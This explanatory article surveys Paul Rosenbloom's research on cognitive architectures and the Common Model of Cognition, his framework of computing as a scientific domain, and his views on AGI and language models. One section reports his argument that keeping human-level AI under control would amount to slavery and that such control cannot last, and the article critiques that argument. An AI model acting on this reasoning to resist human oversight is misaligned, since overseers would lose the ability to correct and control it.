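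Rosenbloom concedes that some agreement among Soar, ACT-R and Sigma was to be expected. But he says that Soar and ACT-R started from rather different bases, and that Anderson began the work that led to ACT-R before he came to Carnegie Mellon in 1978. Yet Soar and ACT-R are now more like each other than either is like Sigma, which disagrees with the Common Model more often. If a shared origin explained the agreement, one would expect Soar and Sigma to be the closest pair. He adds that all three also drew on a wider body of research, and that researchers have since related more than a dozen architectures to the Common Model.

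The reply shows that the model is more than an inheritance from Newell, but not that Soar and ACT-R reached the same design independently, because their builders had worked in the same place and followed each other's work for decades. The dozen later comparisons would be stronger evidence if the model were less abstract, since a very general outline is easy to fit. The brain scans don't depend on this shared history, but they are evidence only about the links between modules. Better evidence would come from groups with no ties to Carnegie Mellon who independently arrived at the model's more specific assumptions, such as choosing one action per cycle.

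### Emotion and the limits of consensus

The community effort has slowed. The three founders set up eight working groups, on topics from language to the brain, and chose not to lead any so that others would step forward. Some groups produced reports for the 2018 symposium, but all later became inactive. Rosenbloom thinks this is because the Common Model is at best a side interest for most researchers. The founders then brought in Stocco as a fourth partner and began holding single-topic workshops, starting with emotion in June 2022.

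In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) divide emotion into three kinds of processing. "Cold" processing is reasoning about emotions, such as working out why a friend is angry, and the model's existing modules can do it. "Hot" processing belongs to the body, which the model doesn't describe. The proposal adds "warm" processing, which lies between the two and consists of the fixed machinery that produces emotional states and lets them affect thought.

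It consists of two new modules. One, for metacognitive assessment, monitors the rest of the mind for signals such as surprise and familiarity. The other, for emotion, combines those signals with perception, reasoning and the state of the body into a few numbers, such as how pleasant and how intense the current state is. If someone hears a threat, for example, reasoning identifies it as one, and the emotion module can then prepare the body to respond. The emotion module can also change which memories come to mind and which action the person chooses.

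Sigma's use of surprise and desirability to direct attention was one precedent. But the authors aren't sure that assessment needs its own module, since each existing module might do its own monitoring. They sent the workshop's attendees an open request for comments and a questionnaire, but even this group didn't reach a consensus. Emotion is therefore still a proposal, not part of the Common Model. Rosenbloom nonetheless sees a good chance that the Common Model will have a larger and more lasting effect than Soar, ACT-R or Sigma.

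### A map of AI techniques

The Common Model is an attempt to identify similarities among humanlike architectures. Rosenbloom also wanted to see how techniques differ across all of AI and cognitive science, so he built a map from two distinctions.

A technique is asymmetric if it works in one direction and symmetric if it can work in any direction. The rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella" works only from the rain to the umbrella. The logical statement "all whales are mammals" lets a reasoner conclude that a whale is a mammal, or that something that isn't a mammal isn't a whale. A technique is controlled if it has to make choices along the way, as a chess player does, and uncontrolled if it can run without making any.

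Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of thinking. Rosenbloom placed Soar, the Common Model and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, on the map as follows:

| Kind of thinking | Soar | AlphaZero | Common Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction (asymmetric, uncontrolled) | Rules | Feedforward neural network | Procedural memory |
| Reasoning (symmetric, uncontrolled) | Facts and episodes | None | Declarative memory |
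| Deliberation (asymmetric, controlled) | Selecting and carrying out operators | Game moves | Selecting and carrying out actions |
| Reflection (symmetric, controlled) | Subgoals | Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible moves | None |

AlphaZero looks surprisingly like Soar in that its neural network reacts to a position much as Soar's rules react to a situation, and its search serves the same role as Soar's subgoals. AlphaZero lacks a memory for facts that it can reason from in any direction. The Common Model has that memory but no way to consider alternatives before acting.

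A system with such a gap can still do well, as AlphaZero was extremely good at its games. Rosenbloom doesn't insist that every architecture fill all four places, but he wants them all because the techniques have different strengths. Asymmetric techniques tend to be precise and quick to respond, while symmetric ones tend to be correct and robust, so a general mind would benefit from having both.

The map is also coarse. It puts rules and feedforward neural networks in the same place, so Rosenbloom needs a third distinction, between symbols and quantities, to separate them. He sorts 31 older contrasts under "asymmetric" and "symmetric", including skill and knowledge, classification and clustering, and executable code and source code. Pairs this varied risk making the two terms too loose to explain much. He grants that differences will remain within each pair, and in his memoir he called the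 work preliminary. He also includes it in his 2026 book *On Minds*.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025), which Rosenbloom co-wrote, suggests how to fill this gap in the Common Model so that it covers reasoning about one's own thinking. Some architectures put special modules on top of ordinary thought for this purpose. The proposal instead gives the model's existing modules more information to work with. Working memory would receive reports on how each module is doing, such as a report that an attempt to remember has failed. An episodic memory would record past situations. Working memory could also hold imagined situations, marked so that the agent doesn't mistake them for real ones.

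In one of the paper's examples, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the whole episode and notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again. It imagines that it has just stored one item and has more to store, suppresses the step of closing the door, and learns to leave the door open in that situation in future.

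The proposal would supply the missing reflection, but it doesn't summarize what existing architectures share. Soar already has a separate episodic memory, while ACT-R and Sigma provide only some of the functions of one. Soar and Sigma can hold imagined situations in their subgoals, but ACT-R has no such mechanism, so programmers have to write conventions for this into its knowledge. Because the proposal follows Soar most closely, the case for it depends on whether humanlike minds need these abilities, not on agreement among the architectures.

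### Computing as a fourth great domain

Rosenbloom's earlier book *On Computing: The Fourth Great Scientific Domain* (2012) covers the broader question of how computing and the study of minds fit among the sciences. It grew out of his decade away from architecture research, when he worked on projects ranging from biomedical imaging to disaster response and looked for what connected them.

People commonly divide science into physical, life and social sciences, but Rosenbloom found no standard definition of what makes these three a set. In *Towards a Conceptual Framework for the Digital Humanities* (Rosenbloom, 2012), he defines a great scientific domain as the understanding and shaping of the interactions among a large and distinctive body of structures and processes. Structures are the things a science deals with, and processes change them. The physical sciences deal with matter, energy and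 forces, the life sciences with living things and how they grow, reproduce and die, and the social sciences with people, what they make, and how they think and behave. Computing deals with information and its transformation, which Rosenbloom thinks is enough to make it a fourth domain.

In this definition, "understanding" is roughly science and "shaping" is roughly engineering. Rosenbloom includes both in every domain, so medicine, for example, belongs to the shaping side of the life sciences. This matters most for computing, where people have usually built the things they study.

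He writes the domains as P, L, S and C and connects them with two relations. Implementation, written as a slash, means that structures and processes in one domain combine to produce those basic to another. Molecules make up cells, so life is L/P. Interaction, written as an arrow, means that one domain influences another or that both influence each other. A sensor that sends readings to a computer is P→C.

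Rosenbloom writes artificial intelligence as S/C. The S stands for intelligent behavior, because he counts individual thought as part of the social domain, and the C stands for the computing that produces it. The expression is the same whether the result is real intelligence or only a simulation, and he leaves that dispute open. Human-computer interaction also combines people and computing, but it is written S↔C because the computer interacts with a mind instead of taking the place of one. For example, a person types a question, the computer changes what is on the screen, and the person reacts to the change.

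The notation also shows how AI relates to the study of the brain. A human mind is S/L, because a living brain implements it. The Common Model tries to describe the S that the human mind shares with AI.

Longer expressions nest these relations. Rosenbloom writes a robot as l/(P↔C), where a physical body and a computer interact and together simulate life, shown by the lowercase l. He writes a person with a computer-controlled artificial limb as L/(L↔l/(P↔C)), where the living body interacts with the limb, which is a robot, and the two together make a new kind of living thing.

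When Rosenbloom presented these ideas at Carnegie Mellon, one of the strongest objections was that they make mathematics part of computing. He answers that equations, theorems and proofs are structures made of information, so they belong to the domain that deals with information. He doesn't count mathematics as a great domain of its own because it studies these structures with almost no processes acting on them. He considered calling the whole domain the information sciences or the mathematical sciences, but chose computing because the word suggests transformation as well as structure.

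This answer follows from his definition, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects the definition. It is also debatable whether mathematics is static, since mathematicians study algorithms and systems that change over time. Rosenbloom himself asks for extra skepticism because he developed the definition with computing and the three traditional domains already in mind. His classification is better judged by whether it helps people notice what they would otherwise miss.

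He tried this on the digital humanities, comparing his notation with a published list of five ways in which computing and the humanities meet. All five fit, and the notation suggested two that were missing from the list. One was C→H, in which computers create works such as stories and drawings. In 2012, years before generative AI made such work commonplace, Rosenbloom wrote that this area was in its infancy but could become a major one. Programs that wrote simple poems already existed, so the notation drew attention to a neglected subject rather than a new one. He made a few attempts to find unexplored areas of computing in the same way, and says that this use still lies mostly in the future.

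*On Computing* had less effect than Rosenbloom had hoped. *Nature* gave it a favorable review, and Seberger and Knobel (2014) reviewed it for an information science journal. By the time of his memoir, it had 81 citations, and he had concluded that the field as a whole had paid it little attention. Many of its readers belonged to the small group who study computing as a discipline. He and a colleague built a required course for USC's first-year computing students around the book, but students had mixed reactions, and after a few years the department replaced it with a more conventional course. The department also tried describing its research areas in his terms but gave up because they needed too much explanation. His ideas were better received in Europe, where a committee on computing education cited an article he had written with Peter Denning, and in the digital humanities, where the first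 reader on the subject reprinted one of his articles. Rosenbloom kept using the book's framework, including in his defense of research on artificial general intelligence.

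## What has Rosenbloom said about artificial general intelligence and its consequences?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with the breadth of human intelligence, rather than skill at one kind of task. Rosenbloom told MIRI in 2013 that general human-level intelligence had been his main goal since he entered AI in the 1970s. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, raised an objection he often heard from AI scientists, that talking about AGI is useless because it has no clear definition.

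Rosenbloom found none of the existing definitions of intelligence satisfactory, and he used a loose one in his introductory classes. He told students that intelligence is the set of underlying capabilities that let a system be "general, literate, rational, autonomous and collaborative". The definition gives no way to measure these qualities and no threshold that a system has to reach.

Rosenbloom defended the vague goal with an idea from *On Computing*, that doing science means increasing understanding over time, at least on average. This leaves room for informal work as well as careful measurement. He also thought that researchers who work only on precise problems can show steady progress on a metric, but that the metric may not quite measure what they set out to achieve. He said he often learned more from new conjectures with little evidence than from small, carefully tested ideas.

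This is a fair defense of exploring, but a researcher who works this way still needs a way to find out when a conjecture is wrong. Rosenbloom admitted that methods in the AGI community could seem "quite sketchy". In his memoir, he adds that once a field has strong methods, its members stop accepting work that relies on weaker ones, even on questions the strong methods can't yet handle. Researchers can avoid this by founding a new field, as the AGI community did, but that field may become insular and irrelevant. His own answer was to attend both AGI and mainstream conferences.

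Muehlhauser also asked how Sigma compared with other designs for AGI, and Rosenbloom placed them on a scale from few mechanisms to many. At the first end he put AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable account of its environment, gives simpler accounts more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This takes unlimited computing power, so people can only run approximations. At the other end he put an architecture called LIDA. Sigma was close to AIXI but stopped short of it so that it could run at a useful speed. The scale ranks the designs by simplicity, not by how well they work, and Rosenbloom declined to compare them in detail.

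Rosenbloom's only near-term forecast was that work on AGI would affect society in much the same way as other computing, which had already made people more productive and connected them, but had eliminated some jobs while creating others. He didn't specify when "the near future" would end, so the forecast can't be checked exactly. He also gave no date for AGI and no probability that anyone would build it. For the longer term he offered two arguments, which he called speculations, and said he had no particular expertise on the subject.

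### Is there room above human intelligence?

Muehlhauser had described MIRI's worry that machines smarter than people would steer the future, perhaps in a direction people would not want. Rosenbloom thought computers clearly could be superhuman at specialized tasks, but he wasn't sure that human general intelligence is far enough below the best possible to leave machines much "headroom." The singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever smarter successors, depends on that headroom.

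His reason came from rational analysis, an approach to psychology that John Anderson developed. Researchers who use it assume that a mental ability is close to the best solution to some problem in people's surroundings. Anderson argued, for example, that people forget a fact about as fast as they become less likely to need it. If thought in general is like this, Rosenbloom said, people may already be "optimally evolved (within certain limits)" for their environment.

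The words in parentheses matter because a human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and must learn everything within one lifetime. The best mind within those limits may be far from the best mind that a building full of computers could run. Forgetting, for instance, is a good policy only if keeping and searching old memories takes resources.

Being well adapted to one environment also doesn't imply being near the best in others. Human ancestors lived in small groups and had no need to prove theorems or keep track of a million shipments. Evolution works by small changes, so it can get stuck at the kind of local optimum that Rosenbloom warned AI researchers about. It also favors whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always greater intelligence. Rational analysis is therefore a reason to question whether there is headroom, but not to think there is none.

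Rosenbloom also conceded that the practical stakes don't depend on whether anything can be much smarter than the smartest human. Even if nothing can, AGI might provide an endless supply of systems that are equally smart. A thousand copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as 4,200 people with 40-hour weeks. Or engineers might combine a human-level system with specialized tools that are already superhuman. He thought this alone could be a significant advantage, and it would be enough to raise much of MIRI's worry about who steers the future.

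In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) returned to the question with a more exact definition. ("Explorting" combines exploring and exploiting.) He treats real minds as approximations to an ideal, such as an agent that always chooses the best action given its goals, memories and sensations. A singularity would need an artificial system that comes closer to the ideal than people do, then a chain of successors, each better than the last by a percentage that never shrinks.

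On this definition the ideal is a ceiling. As an illustration, suppose people reach a fraction h of the ideal and each generation improves on the last by a fraction r. The score after n generations is then

h(1 + r)^n

which cannot exceed 1. If h is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the chain can run for only seven generations, and it ends at slightly less than twice the human level. If h is 0.01, it can run for 48 generations and ends at about 97 times the human level. Nobody knows the value of h. Rosenbloom writes only that he doubts there is clearly enough headroom for exponential improvement, at least beyond a small number of steps.

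Falling slightly short of the ideal can also matter more than it seems to. If a system gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 500-step task without a mistake less than 1 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so about 61 percent of the time. So people could be close to the ideal by one measure and still be far worse than a machine at long tasks.

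### Would it be wrong to keep AGI under control?

In the MIRI interview, Rosenbloom also guessed that if AGI reached the human level, people would have to extend themselves, through genetic changes or by merging with computers, or become marginal. He objected to proposals like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that make robots obey and protect people, because they assume that AGI will stay in subjection. If machines equaled people "in intelligence and other attributes", he said, keeping them in subjection would be a new form of slavery that degraded both sides. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee such control forever. He concluded that people would have to take the ethical high ground, even if AI might eventually supersede them.

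The moral part of this argument depends on what the "other attributes" are. In his 2023 essay, Rosenbloom defines a slave as a subordinate that is someone's property, is aware of itself, and has purposes that "truly matter" to it. Under this definition, a very capable system to which nothing matters would be a tool, and owning it would not wrong anyone. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower than it was in 2013, because human-level intelligence no longer seems enough to make an owned system a slave. The definition is also hard to apply. Rosenbloom says it remains unclear what makes something truly matter to a being, or how the idea would carry over to machines.

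The practical part is a weaker reason to give up control. Even if people can't control a system forever, they may still have good reason to control it for years while they find out what it will do. If control is bound to fail eventually, the system's goals also matter more.

Muehlhauser was worried about a separate question, whether such machines would share human aims, and Rosenbloom didn't address it in the interview. A machine could deserve rights and still have goals that are disastrous for people, and treating it well would not by itself change those goals.

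In 2023, Rosenbloom discussed the goals of AIs. He defines alignment as resolving goals that can't all be achieved together, and says that AI alignment does this by adjusting the AI's goals and its freedom to pursue them. He is concerned that this could turn AIs into slaves. He also questions whether anyone can align a sufficiently intelligent agent in advance if it acts in an open world, where it will meet situations that its designers never considered. He would prefer AIs to become "responsible members of society", which weigh an action by what they know, what matters to them, and what they know matters to others.

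His second concern is serious, but his alternative does not remove the problem of aims. A con artist knows what matters to other people. A responsible AI would also have to care about it, and getting an AI to care is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do. Rosenbloom suggests that such an AI may need purposes of its own. Those purposes could conflict with human ones, and are also part of what would make it a slave if someone owned it. He doesn't expect good membership to happen by itself, though. His definitions allow for a "governor", an agent that makes sure another agent meets its responsibilities, and he asks whether corporations need tighter limits because their only explicit goal may be profit.

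### What he has said since about language models

Rosenbloom's public statements after 2013 were mostly about how to build minds rather than the consequences of building them. In his memoir, he describes the 2022 article he wrote with Lebiere and Laird for general readers as a piece on the Common Model and AGI. In January 2023 he discussed cognitive architectures on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*, 2023). According to his own list of interviews, he also appeared live on CNN International that year to discuss technology leaders' call for a pause in the AI race. In the essay he drafted that June, he takes no position on a pause but gives his most detailed assessment of large language models.

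In the essay, Rosenbloom divides intelligence into three levels. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout life. Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten more qualities, which he drew largely from lists by researchers in cognitive architecture and AGI. He then compares these levels with a language model that only predicts the next word.

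| Quality | Rosenbloom's assessment of a plain language model |
|---|---|
| Immediate intelligence | Present, but only for predicting the next word |
| Learning throughout life | Approximated, since the model learns before use and not during it |
| Working on a broad range of goals | Very good, and in some ways superhuman |
| Fitting its environment, imagining possible futures, using language | Approximated |
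| Awareness, collaboration, social behavior, education | Minimal |
| Feelings and purposes | Absent |

Rosenbloom compared a language model to an amplified subconscious with nothing to restrain it. He saw no reason to think language models were a major step toward a singularity, because they were superhuman in breadth but not in depth.

This verdict can't be applied to current systems, because Rosenbloom deliberately left out additions such as reinforcement learning that developers have since made routine. He warned that these might significantly change the analysis. For example, he argued that a plain model acts rationally on a user's request only by chance, because its real goal is to predict words. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for completing the request. Models that write out their reasoning can also compare possible steps before they act, which is part of what he found lacking.

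In his memoir, which a journal accepted in January 2024 and published in late 2025, Rosenbloom credits language models with "awe-inspiring generality" but also sees "dangerous incompleteness" in them. He considers them to some extent a reincarnation of the Instructable Production System, a 1970s project he joined as a student. The project tried to build a rule-based program that could learn tasks from instructions in English. It failed, and he now thinks it was decades too early. He expected the gaps in language models to renew interest in cognitive architectures.

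Rosenbloom (2026) brings these lines of thought together in *On Minds*, which MIT Press scheduled for August 2026. Its first part covers architectures, symbols, intelligence and theories, and part of the book grew out of his thoughts on intelligence. He had already revised a position on symbols that his adviser, Newell, helped establish. Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that a physical system needs to manipulate symbols to be generally intelligent, and that any system that does so has the means to be. Rosenbloom (2023) writes in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* that neural networks and cognitive architectures have both weakened this hypothesis. He proposes replacing it with a hybrid that helps connect symbolic and neural approaches, so his case for architectures doesn't depend on neural networks failing.

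### Do language models still need an architecture?

In his memoir, Rosenbloom makes the modest claim that there must be at least one path to unified AI that follows the blueprint of the human mind. Success on another path doesn't refute this, but it weakens the practical reason for following the blueprint. Language models became very broad through training on huge amounts of text, and nobody had to give them separate memories for facts and skills or a procedure for handling impasses. Rosenbloom sums up the lesson of language models as "learning is generality".

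Rosenbloom counts a language model's fixed network structure as part of its architecture, together with the algorithms that train and run it. Nearly every AI program has an architecture in this sense, so the fact that language models have one doesn't help the case for designs like Soar. A more useful question is whether a general system needs some of the parts that Soar's builders put in by hand, such as long-term memories and a cycle for choosing actions.

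Developers of language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act over many steps, often add such parts. Rosenbloom cites an early example, *Generative Agents* (2023) by Park, O'Brien and colleagues. They filled a simulated town with 25 characters, gave each one a record of its experiences, and had the model draw conclusions from the record and make plans. When they removed parts of this design, human judges found the characters less believable. This is direct evidence that the added parts helped, although believable behavior is not the same as general intelligence.

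In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers, Yao and colleagues explicitly linked language agents to older work, taking Soar as one of their main models. They described agents in terms of working memory, long-term memories for events, facts and skills, and a repeated cycle of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. A coding agent might put an error message into working memory, look up notes on a similar bug, consider two repairs, try one and save what it learned. In Soar, rules would propose and compare the repairs, whereas a language model can do both by generating text, so programmers have far less knowledge to write by hand.

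The resemblance supports Rosenbloom's view that a mind needs more than one good component. It is weaker evidence for any particular architecture, because almost any program that acts over time needs somewhere to store its situation and some way to choose what to do next. An agent can have both without Soar's impasses or chunking, or Sigma's single kind of graph. To find out whether humanlike memory and control make a system more general, researchers would have to add and remove those parts one at a time, keeping the model the same, and test each version on many kinds of tasks.
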